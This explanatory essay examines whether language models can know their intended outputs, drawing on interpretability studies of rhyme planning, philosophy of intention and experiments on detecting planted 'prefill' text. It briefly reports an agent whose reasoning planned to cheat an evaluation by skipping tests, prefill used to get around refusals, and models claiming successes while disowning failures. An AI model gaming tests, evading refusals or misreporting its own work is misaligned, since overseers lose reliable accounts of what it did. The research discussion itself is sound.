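# Can AI systems know what they intended to output, and can they be held to account by audit?

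## What is being asked when we ask whether an AI knows what it meant to say?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks, and so do AI agents, which can also send emails, edit files and make payments. When one of these systems produces something wrong, people tend to ask it whether it meant to, as they would ask a colleague. The system usually answers, and researchers have begun to test whether its answer has any connection with what happened inside the network. Lawyers and auditors have a related problem, since they need to tie an output to somebody's decision whether or not the system can help them.

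### How a language model produces text

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", in which one widespread scheme keeps "beautiful" whole and splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Each token then becomes a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through a stack of layers (at least 12 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). Within a layer, an attention mechanism brings in information from earlier tokens, and a further calculation refines the result for each token separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and the last step turns them into a probability for every possible next token. One run from the text so far to these probabilities is called a forward pass.

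Something still has to pick a token. Usually ordinary software outside the network draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and this is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the favourite. If the network gives token i the raw score z_i, then its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same scores give 99.2 percent, 0.8 percent and almost nothing. At temperature 2, they give roughly 69, 21 and 10 percent. At temperature 0, by convention, the software takes the top token without a random draw. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) took sample transcripts from Anthropic's Claude models at temperature 0 and ran the repeated trials at temperature 1.

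The chosen token is added to the text, and the next forward pass starts from the longer text. The network itself stays the same between passes, so the model's only record of its earlier words is the conversation so far, apart from stored activations. Attention needs some of the activations from earlier tokens, and the software normally stores these rather than computing them again. A fresh pass over the same text would reproduce them, apart from rounding differences. They can carry traces of what the network was about to produce at each point, including the most probable token when a different one was sampled, while the text shows only the token that was chosen.

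Developers make an agent by wrapping the model in code that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness assembles the model's input, reads its output, calls outside tools such as a payment system, and feeds the results back to the model for another round.

### An invoice for 940 pounds

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice arrives for 940 pounds and the agent pays 9,400. The bank lets it pay anything under 10,000 pounds without a signature, so nobody looks at the payment until the supplier calls. A clerk then asks the agent what happened, and it replies that it meant to pay 940 and that the larger figure was a slip.

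Several explanations fit these facts. The paper invoice may have shown "940.0", and the scanning software may have lost the decimal point, in which case the model accurately copied the 9400 in its input. The input may have been correct and the activations still settled on 9,400, perhaps because the supplier's last three invoices were for that amount. Or the network may have put 90 percent on the token "940" and 8 percent on the token "9", and the sampler picked "9". A comma and "400" could then easily follow, because every later pass had the "9" in its input. Or the model may have written 940, and a fault in the harness multiplied it by ten.

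All four cases produce the same bank statement. The agent's claim that it meant 940 fits the unlucky draw and the harness fault but is false in the other two cases. The clerk can't tell from the wording of the reply which case she is in.

### Words for what goes in and what comes out

Prefill is text that someone else places in the model's turn. A developer who wants a reply in the data format JSON can type the opening brace, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommends this use. Lindsey describes prefill as putting words in the model's mouth, and notes that people also use it to get models to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Planted words look the same on the page as the model's own, though models sometimes disown them. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept prefill, according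 to the software maker Agno's release note *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, such as "Total is 9,400, under the limit, pay now." The model generates this text token by token, like the rest of its output. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) cite an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought contained its plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping the tests on its code, but they warn that the written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produces the action.

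Fine-tuning and concept injection alter a model in different ways. Fine-tuning means training a finished network further on narrower data, as when the bank trains its model on several thousand of its own past payment orders. This changes the network's weights, the numbers that are set by training and stay fixed during use. Concept injection leaves the weights alone and changes the activations during a single run. To make a pattern for "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one successful trial, it reported something related to loudness or shouting. The method is useful because the experimenter knows which concept was injected and can check the model's answer against it.

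That answer is a self-report, which covers anything a model produces about its own states, reasons, intentions or past outputs. "I meant to pay 940" is one. A confabulation is a sincere-sounding explanation that does not come from the real cause, such as "I included the late fee" from an agent whose records contain no late fee. Introspection is much rarer than self-report, because the report must be accurate and the state it describes must have caused it through processes inside the network. Lindsey excludes a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" (the transformer is the usual design for these networks), because training alone can produce that sentence without the model inspecting anything. He also excludes a model that infers its state by rereading its own earlier output, since any outsider with the transcript could do the same.

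### Three things that "intended" can mean

When people complain that an AI system did something unintended, they usually mean that its makers or owners didn't intend it. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, bases an account of liability on this sense of intention. Different people choose the training objective, select the data, write the deployment instructions, decide on the safeguards and type the request. For Hilbert, an output combines these human intentions, and the machine contributes none of its own. He compares a language model to a die with astronomically many sides, whose maker shaped the odds without choosing the result. The comparison suits an agent that runs at temperature 1, but it is less apt at temperature 0, where the software makes no random draw and the input almost entirely determines the output. The maker still cannot predict that output, but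 mainly because of ignorance rather than chance.

In a second sense, the intended output is the one that the model's internal state was already set to produce before the output appeared. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a plain-language account of Lindsey's experiments, uses "intention", in quotation marks, for the model's stored prediction of the next token. This sense doesn't involve any wish or awareness. Its advantage is that someone with access to the activations can look for the intention. An intended output in this sense can differ from what the humans wanted. If the activations were already set to produce 9,400, then 9,400 was the intended output, even though everyone at the bank wanted 940.

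*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) uses a broader notion of intention, under which a system that pursues a specified objective behaves in a "functionally intentional" way, whatever one thinks about machine consciousness. That seems fair for an agent that pays an invoice, but it is too coarse for the question about the amount, because the agent was pursuing the goal of paying the supplier in all four histories.

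"Meant to say" can also refer to what a person means by her words. Linguists study this in pragmatics, which, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, deals with the speaker's intent and the setting as well as the literal sense. A bookkeeper who tells a colleague "pay them the usual" means a particular sum, though her words don't name it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, on whom Hilbert draws, argued that the same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. When a clerk misreads an invoice, she types 9,400 and pays the supplier on purpose, but she overpays by mistake. If she later explains that she meant to pay what was owed, she also takes on responsibility for correcting the error. Whether a language model ever means anything in this way is disputed. Researchers can look for intended outputs in the thinner sense without settling that question, because a state can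 be set to produce a token whether or not anyone means anything by it.

### Knowing it and answering for it

Two questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether an AI system can know what it intended to output. The second is whether other people can establish what the output was, where it came from and what led to it, well enough to hold someone to account.

Self-knowledge of the first kind belongs to what psychologists call metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed the research in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no agreed definition of the term for language models and no settled answer on whether the models have the capacity or only mimic it. The question about intended output concerns monitoring and is narrower than most of what they cover. A model might be well calibrated about how often its answers are right and still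 not know whether it was set to write 940.

Accountability requires someone to explain and justify their conduct to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. *Follow the Norm* (2026) takes from this tradition the principle that judges go by the explanation they receive, since they cannot observe anyone's inner processes. The paper applies this principle to AI systems, treating the system as a stand-in for an accountable actor for the purposes of audit only. On this view, even an explanation made up afterwards reveals which norms the model gives priority to. That may be what the judges want when an ethical choice is disputed, but it is much less useful for the invoice. "I followed the supplier's bill" shows a respectable norm but does nothing about the extra 8,460 pounds.

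Knowledge of one's intentions and auditability can each exist without the other. A payroll program from the 1980s has no knowledge of itself, but a competent auditor can trace every penny it paid out. A sole trader may know what he meant by each payment but have thrown away the receipts. Hilbert reports a legal idea called "speech certainty" that links the two. It holds that words count as someone's speech only if the speaker knows what they are saying when they say it. An engineer who trains a language model does not know which tokens it will produce for a given customer, so on this test the output is not the engineer's speech. But the test bears on who, if anyone, has a speaker's rights. A bank can still owe its supplier a correction, and its regulator an explanation, even if the output is nobody's speech.

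An investigator who comes to the invoice afterwards would want to know four things:

- What did the system output? The figure on the bank statement is not enough, because the harness stands between the model and the payment. She needs the model's own text and the instruction that reached the payment tool.
- Which model produced it, and from what inputs?
- Was the model's internal state set to produce 9,400 before the figure appeared?
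- Did anyone want 9,400 paid?

Ezell and colleagues give a fairly complete list of what to record about the inputs and the output. They ask developers to keep the developer's and user's instructions, any outside material the model read, its reasoning text, its actions, and separate logs for the parts of the harness. They also ask for the exact model version, the temperature and the random seed (the number used to start the sampling software's random draws), so that someone can try to rerun the event. In the bank's case, the logs alone would expose a lost decimal point or a faulty multiplication. They would not show whether the model had settled on 9,400 or the figure came from an unlucky draw, because the model's text is the same in both cases.

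The same paper classes what went wrong in the agent as cognitive errors, which it divides into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. It defines these as flaws visible in outputs and behaviour, and makes no claim about human-like mental states. An investigator could therefore accurately record "failed to carry the amount over correctly" and still not know whether 9,400 was the intended output. To find out, she needs the next-token probabilities just before the "9", or the activations that produced them. If nobody saved those, she has to run the same model again on the same input.

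Whether anyone wanted 9,400 pounds paid is a question about people, and unless there was fraud, the answer is no. Hilbert thinks people are still liable if their deliberate decisions made that kind of output a foreseeable risk, even if nobody intended the specific output. The investigator would therefore ask whoever let an agent pay up to 10,000 pounds unchecked what they knew about its error rate.

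## Is there anything in a language model that could count as an intended output?

A language model doesn't have to represent a word in a forward pass eight tokens before writing it, so its intended output might never be more than the most likely next token. Rhyming verse offers a convenient check, because the last word of one line restricts the last word of the next. A model could begin the second line without representing an ending and choose a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or its activations could already represent an ending, which would then influence the words leading up to it.

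### The rabbit and the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They trained a more readable network to imitate parts of the original. Many of its 30 million components, called features, are active only for one recognisable concept. The team worked backwards from "rabbit" to the features that had contributed to it, and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected the rhyme to come together at the end of the line.

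An active feature may have no effect on the output, so the team also intervened on the features. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended on "habit" much more often and changed the wording before it to fit. When they suppressed the features for both words and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, the last word changed again, but only if they intervened at the line break. They also found that the "rabbit" features had contributed to the model's choice of the word "like", which sets up the comparison.

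The team injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. One of the published successes ends in "hare", so either the team counted leniently or the feature represents the animal rather than the word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the features may not have captured the plan. The tracing method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as a biased sample.

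### Other models and other sentences

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, because the model is proprietary. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler intervention on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged the activations at the end of many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token while the model wrote. One model had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the final word of the second, and had the model fill the gap. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than by chance, so the earlier words had been leading up to the rhyme.

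For most of these models, however, the intervention worked only on the last word of the first line, which makes the result weaker evidence of a plan. A model that looks back at "wing" whenever it needs a rhyme would also get the rhyme wrong if someone altered the activations on "wing". To separate the two possibilities, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the activations at one position with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a swap at the line break moved 63 percent of the lines to the other rhyme, though they had only five pairs of poems and the 95 percent interval runs from 48 to 78. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same swap did almost nothing. Ma and Rui could still read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break in those two models, so the information was present there but the models didn't use it from that position.

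Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found no plan at the line break in four small open models, the largest with 2.6 billion weights. When he injected a word there, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. Replacing everything the network had computed at the line break changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He sees this as a limit on where the Anthropic result holds, not a refutation of it, because his models are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

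Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for calling any of this planning. The model must represent a later word, and that representation must cause it to write both the word and a context in which the word fits. A probe (a small classifier trained on activations) could predict the next several numbers from a model that is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting in twos requires no plan. In their clearest case, which is much shorter than a line of verse, a model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest model they traced, with 14 billion weights, usually got "an" right, but did worse when they switched off its "accountant" features. Boosting such features fivefold corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

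Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence in couplets. They could push the larger models to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but the words leading up to it didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words had. Maar and colleagues had found that these words did favour the new rhyme. The results may disagree because the tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before checking whether the second line favoured the new rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen compared the old and new wording with the push towards the new rhyme still in place.

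How far ahead a coming word can be read from a model's internal states depends heavily on the kind of text. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that when a model chooses between "a" and "an", the five best guesses read from its late layers include the word after the article around 90 percent of the time. In general text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted words eight tokens ahead no better than guesses based on word frequencies. An agent that starts a sentence about an invoice may therefore have no amount ready until shortly before it writes one.

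A word may also be readable in a model's activations even when the model is not going to write it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a tool that lists the words an activation would make a model more likely to write, now or later, on average over many contexts. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists contained "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The lists switched to the next token only in the final few layers. Anthropic therefore warns that an active pattern does not mean the model is producing that word. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites evidence that activations can also preserve correct continuations that the model never writes, and cautions that several mechanisms could explain this. So if the bank's investigator found traces of 9,400 in the agent's activations, she would still have to alter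 those traces in a rerun and see whether the payment changed.

### When the sampler draws an unlikely word

Suppose a lender uses a model to sort loan applications. For one applicant, the network assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "approve", 0.3 to "refer" and 0.1 to "refuse", and the sampler draws "refuse". At temperature 1, it would draw "refuse" for about one in ten applicants with identical files. Before the draw, nothing inside the network distinguishes the applicants who get "refuse" from those who get "approve".

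Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, coins "selection misattribution" for the mistake of inferring from an unlucky draw that the model preferred what it wrote. He proposes judging preference by the order of the scores. On that view, the intended output was "approve", and "refuse" was a slip that happened outside the network. Most people would describe it that way if "approve" had a probability of 0.99. The view is less convincing at 0.6, and if "approve" had 0.34 and two other words had 0.33 each, the network doesn't seem to have been set to produce any of them.

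The most likely word may also not express the most likely answer. If the network gave "approve" a probability of 0.4, "refuse" 0.25, "decline" 0.2 and "reject" 0.15, "approve" would be the most likely word, but the other three would total 0.6, and three in five applicants would be turned down. To find the most likely answer, an investigator would have to add up the probabilities of words that mean the same thing, and someone would have to decide which words those are.

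Another possibility is that the network intended the whole distribution. This is right when a user asks for a simulated coin toss, because the network should then give heads and tails equal probability. For the loan, it oddly implies that no draw could be a mistake, because "refuse" was one of the intended outcomes. It also leaves open which distribution the network intended, since the lender's choice of temperature changes the odds. But a regulator looking at the lender's whole business would probably care more about the odds than about any single letter, because a rule that refuses one in ten identical applicants is objectionable whichever applicant is refused.

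Perhaps, instead, a model intends nothing until its output is sampled. Shkolnikov makes this plausible with a guessing game in which the user tells a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the user asks for the number. Suppose the software runs at temperature 0 until that last question and samples only the answer. The model may then answer 7 in one run and 3 in another, although its state before the question was the same in both, so neither answer can be a number it had already chosen in that run. Shkolnikov calls the assumption that it had already chosen "deferred commitment". The model might still have been more likely to answer 7 all along, but a tendency shared by every run is not the secret choice the user asked for.

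Once "refuse" is in the text, the model may go on to write that the applicant's income doesn't cover the repayments, and by the second paragraph the whole letter is consistent with a decision to refuse. The text and activations now favour refusal, so the model is committed to it in that sense, but the commitment began with a random draw. If we called that draw the intended output, any accidental choice would count as intended once the model had written a sentence defending it.

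The poems show that this account is incomplete, because some endings are in place before the words leading to them are drawn. In the rabbit experiment, the team resampled the whole second line up to 500 times, and interventions at the line break still shifted the odds of the final word. A planned ending can thus survive much of the randomness in the words before it, but a decision that depends on a single token can change with one draw. Whether there was an intended output therefore has to be established case by case. For a loan decision with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, the most that seems defensible is that the network leaned towards approval.

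### Would a philosopher call it intention?

A planned rhyme is a stored state that influences later words, and philosophers disagree about how much more an intention requires. Anscombe argues in *Intention* (1957) that someone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without having to observe herself. Her example is a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper picks up margarine when butter is on his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record.

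It's hard to say whether the network's probabilities are more like the shopping list or the detective's record. During its early training, the network predicts text that other people wrote. If it favours "approve" and the next word is "refuse", the mistake is in the prediction, as it was in the detective's record. In use, the probabilities govern what the software writes, so a stray "refuse" seems more like the shopper's mistake of buying margarine when the list says butter. But the network does the same kind of calculation in both settings. Anscombe would also expect an intentional act to have an answer to the question "Why?" that gives the agent's reason for doing it, and a rhyme feature on a line break is at best a small part of such an answer.

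Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) makes it easier to count the planned word "rabbit" as intended. It treats intentions as parts of plans. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Tuesday doesn't reconsider the trip without good cause, turns down other engagements for that day, and starts working out how to get to the airport. Hanna and Ameisen's second condition, that the planned word must shape the words before it, is a small-scale version of working out the means. The rhyme studies haven't shown that models resist reconsidering a plan or check whether one plan conflicts with another. A chain of thought may come closer to Bratman's account. If a model writes "refuse, but offer a review" before its letter, that sentence stays in the input and later passes tend to comply with it, even if the word "refuse" was an unlikely sample.

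Ward and co-authors, in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), define intention for AI agents without asking what they are aware of. The idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it acts as it does because of that outcome, so that guaranteeing the outcome by other means would remove its reason. In simplified form, an agent that follows policy π (its way of choosing actions) intends outcome O if there is another policy π′ such that

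E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with O fixed at the value it takes under π]

where U is the agent's utility, a number for how good things are by its own objective, and E is the expected value. The full definition also confines O to the smallest set of outcomes for which this holds.

An agent has an objective that gives it 10 points for a settled bill and takes away 1 point for the bank's transfer fee. Paying scores 9 and doing nothing scores 0, so the agent pays. If someone else were certain to settle the bill, doing nothing would score 10 and the agent would not pay, so it intended to settle the bill. If the fee were certain to fall due anyway, doing nothing would score −1 and the agent would still pay, so the fee was only a side effect.

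Ward and co-authors also use the definition to infer what language models intend from how they behave. This makes it the most practical of these accounts for outside investigators, if they can specify the model's objective. The definition also excludes accidents that look purposeful. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, its output describes a crime and a cover-up. The machine intends neither under this definition, because the coin flips don't depend on what anyone would gain.

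Bender and Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), deny that a model trained only on text can have communicative intent. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intents speakers use them to convey, which concern things outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders and learns to imitate one of them from the patterns in their messages. It can keep up small talk, but when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has nothing useful to send because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

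Functionalists reply that a state counts as an intention because of its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of and however it learned. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), test language models against several theories of this general kind. They rely partly on a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers recovered the contents of the board squares from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 percent, although it had never received a board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have internal representations of the world. They are much more cautious about intentions, because nobody has established whether the models' dispositions to act are stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

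Bender and Koller's octopus argument is also limited to systems that learn from text alone. Developers now train chatbots on human ratings and often on images, and a payment agent's output moves money. Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter.

### What the model would have to know

If the intended output is the most likely word, the lender's model would have to know that "approve" scored highest where the text now reads "refuse". The stored activations may keep some trace of that score, and Lindsey used prefilled words to test whether models can use such traces. If the intended output is the whole distribution, the model would need the figures 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To know the real odds, it would also need the temperature, which is set in software outside the network. If the model intended nothing before the draw, it has no earlier intention to know, and it can learn what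 it is now committed to by reading the letter, as the applicant can.

Anscombe's condition is harder to meet. The model would have to know that it was refusing the loan without reading the word "refuse" back, but nothing in the network could identify the word the sampler would pick before it was picked. At best, the model could know what it was set to write. People don't always meet this condition either. For Bratman, the knowledge would have to last. Halfway through the line, the model would still need access to "rabbit" as the ending it was working towards, and it would have to be able to tell when a new phrase made that ending impossible.

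Under Ward and co-authors' definition, a model can have an intention without knowing about it. To report an intention accurately, the model would have to know what it would have done in a situation that didn't occur, where the outcome was guaranteed whatever it did. Bender and Koller would not accept even an accurate report as evidence of communicative intent if the model had learned to produce it from text alone.

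## Can a model tell its own words from words put in its mouth?

Random sampling can produce a word to which the network gave a low probability. A user can deliberately insert such a word by prefilling it, which makes for a cleaner test because the experimenter knows the word came from outside the model. A model that can consult its own earlier state should disown the planted words and accept the ones it wrote.

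### The word "bread"

Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then filled in the answer himself with a random, unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually apologised and correctly called it an accident.

This proves little so far, because the model could tell from the transcript alone that "bread" is a strange reply, as any reader could, without knowing anything about its own state. Lindsey therefore reran the conversation with concept injection. He left the text unchanged but added a pattern for "bread" to the activations on the original sentence, ahead of the planted word. Claude Opus 4.1 now said that it had meant "bread" and made up a reason for thinking of it, but the reason was so far-fetched that the model backed away from it before the end of its reply.

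Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and planted words, and had another Claude model judge which replies disowned the word. The tested model disowned fewer words when he injected the matching concept. He also injected patterns for unrelated words, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect, and asked the model to copy out the sentence, in case the injection had garbled its reading. When he moved the "bread" pattern to the later question, "Did you mean to say that?", it no longer had the effect. So the pattern has to be present before the planted word, not just when the model answers.

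Of the nine commercial Claude models tested, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest effect, but many of the others also showed some. Psychologists have tried a similar trick on people, playing a word through their headphones that differs from the one they are saying.

Claude may have been right to say that it meant "bread". If the injection had made "bread" the most likely next word, then "bread" was its intended output, even though Lindsey typed it, and only Claude's explanation of why the word came to mind would be false. Similarly, a bank clerk who asks a payment agent about a wrong amount could get an answer in which one part depends on the agent's earlier state and the rest is invented to fit.

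### Remembering an intention or working it out again

Lindsey describes two ways a model could decide whether "bread" was its own word. It could ignore its earlier state, work out from the sentence what it would have said, and compare that with "bread". Or it could look up the activations stored before the planted word, which contain a prediction of what comes next. Only the second method checks what the model intended.

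The two methods usually give the same answer, since the same network is working from the same text. They give different answers when something unusual happened inside the network the first time. A model that works out its answer again from the text would miss this, and an outsider with a copy of the model could work out the same answer. Lindsey's injection creates such a case. The text still gave no reason to say "bread", but the stored activations did, and Claude's answer matched the activations.

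This still doesn't fully separate the two methods. When a model refers back to a sentence, its attention mechanism retrieves activations, which Lindsey had altered. If the altered activations represented the sentence as partly about bread, a fresh estimate of what to say would also produce "bread". The copying check shows that the words were preserved, but not whether their meaning changed. Lindsey describes a spectrum between the two methods, because a model can draw on anything from the raw words to a nearly finished prediction.

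In this test, injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network. In Lindsey's other experiments, where Opus 4.1 named an injected concept without any prefill, the best layer was about two thirds of the way through, but injecting there did not make the model accept the planted word. This fits poorly with the simplest account, in which a pattern that can get the model to say "bread" when asked for a word would also make it treat "bread" as intended. Lindsey concludes that reporting a concept and checking an output against an earlier state probably use different mechanisms.

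The blogger kindgracekind objects more generally that altering activations may change what the model reports afterwards without showing how it detects planted words when nobody has altered anything. The blogger suggests instead putting extra spaces before a finished text, so that every token sits at a different position from where the model produced it. If the model then detects planted words less reliably, it was probably comparing the text with its expectations and not just recognising a style. The test may be too weak, though, because a few extra spaces shouldn't change a good model's predictions much.

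A later experiment avoids artificial concept patterns. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. They planted the opening "Haggis is", let the model finish, and asked it to report whether someone had planted the opening. Just before the report, they replaced the stored activations for the user's request with those from a different request, "Describe haggis". They left the answer unchanged.

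They ran this for five topics on which the model reliably detected the planting. Before the swap, it gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards, the probability was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. The swap also worked in the other direction. When the model had chosen its own food and they swapped in the activations for "Describe haggis", it reported that its own answer had been planted. They produced this false alarm in all eight topics they tried, though not at every moment they made the swap.

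The model therefore seems to reach its verdict only when it needs one, by comparing the answer with something stored in its activations on the request. G. and Lindsey interpret this as a stored intention. The model settles on a topic early, which supports their interpretation. Over 50 samples, it named far fewer different foods than the same network did before its training as a chatbot. Haggis is also a good answer to "Think of a food", so the model couldn't have detected the planted opening by checking only that it fitted the request. But the swapped activations carried the words "Describe haggis" as well as any plan to write about it, so the verdict would also change if the model looked back at the request and worked out afresh what it would have written. G. and Lindsey suspect that the model uses a mixture of strategies, including recognition of its own style.

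The same paper describes another sign that a network registers whose text it is reading. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

With natural logarithms, a loan model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.90, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. A planted opening on an unexpected topic raised the entropy of what followed. However, the verdict "prefilled" apparently doesn't rely on this signal. G. and Lindsey split the effect of their swap into two parts. The part along the network's representations of surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the whole effect. So the network can carry information about a text's origin that it doesn't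 use when answering a direct question.

### Planted opinions

In practice, planted text is rarely one absurd word. For *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Mahajan and colleagues worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They assembled 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and worded each one seven ways. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

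They then planted text favouring the option the model didn't prefer, either in its visible reasoning, at the opening of its answer, or as a complete earlier turn. They asked the model whether all of its text was its own, and allowed only the answers "me" and "not me". Opus 4.5 detected 34 percent of the planted reasoning, 35 percent of the planted openings and 9 percent of the planted turns. It never disowned text in an untouched conversation. Four of the eight models in the comparison, including Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, hardly ever detected the planted text.

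Opus 4.5 did much better with help, detecting 95 percent of the planted reasoning under the most effective prompting. Detection improved a lot when the model could reason before answering and when the prompt explained what to look for. It fell when the model was asked a plainer question that didn't mention planted text. Warning the model at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points, but it also made the model move away from an untouched earlier answer in 12 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent without the warning.

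The reasons Opus 4.5 gave suggest that the 95 percent figure reflects its ability to notice unusual features of the text rather than a memory of what it had written. When it detected planted reasoning, 97 percent of its explanations mentioned an odd structure, usually the visible markers around the reasoning, which it seldom writes when answering a casual question. For planted openings, it mostly cited a tone that didn't sound like its own. For planted turns, half of the explanations mentioned a contradiction with its later answer.

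These explanations are self-reports too, and could be wrong about what produced the verdict, but the experiments on style support them. When another model reworded the planted text but kept the same arguments, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose almost fivefold. When the wording was closer to Opus 4.5's own, detection fell to 6 percent for reasoning and to zero for openings and earlier turns. Wang and colleagues also turned the planted text into pirate dialect. Opus 4.5 disowned 93 percent of it, while DeepSeek V3 accepted all 2,076 pirate passages as its own.

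An outsider who had read enough of Claude's replies could use the same cues, so this kind of detection doesn't require privileged access. The result for well-imitated text also suggests that the model wasn't checking the text against its earlier intentions. The text argued for the option that Opus 4.5 had rejected seven times out of seven, so such a check should have exposed the mismatch whatever the style.

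The preference did affect what the model wrote next. Opus 4.5 moved away from the planted position in 49 percent of the trials with planted reasoning, and in about half of those it also said that all the text was its own. With planted openings, it more often did the reverse, going along with the planted opinion and then correctly answering "not me" in 28 percent of trials. Across all eight models, detecting planted text was almost uncorrelated with resisting it.

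A model can reject reasoning that was planted in its turn and still mistake that reasoning for its own. In one trial, a planted turn condemned a user for waking her niece for school, because children need their sleep. When asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 said that waking the child was fine, and added, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree." It had not written that response. On a set of 331 questions about ethics and AI conduct, it resisted 87 percent of the planted reasoning, but its ability to say whether the reasoning was its own fell close to chance. Someone who read only the transcript would see the model correct a bad answer and admit to having given it, and would probably blame the model.

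### Credit for successes

Wang and colleagues also showed models longer records of work, including attempts to fix bugs in real software, and asked each model whether it had written the assistant's part. Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models, were more likely to claim an attempt as their own if it had succeeded than if it had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, including for most of its own successes.

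Investigators usually ask who did something after it has gone wrong, which is when a model that tends to claim successes and disown failures is least reliable. If the bank's payment agent had the same bias, the overpayment would make it more likely to deny having written the instruction. The denial could be true if someone had planted the instruction, but it would be weak evidence that anyone had.

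A fault in the testing software accounted for part of the apparent self-recognition. When the software reloaded saved conversations, it inserted hidden formatting tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written those messages, and its answers changed substantially when the researchers removed the tags. Performance also varied with the material. Opus 4.5 did well on the software records and was close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 did the opposite.

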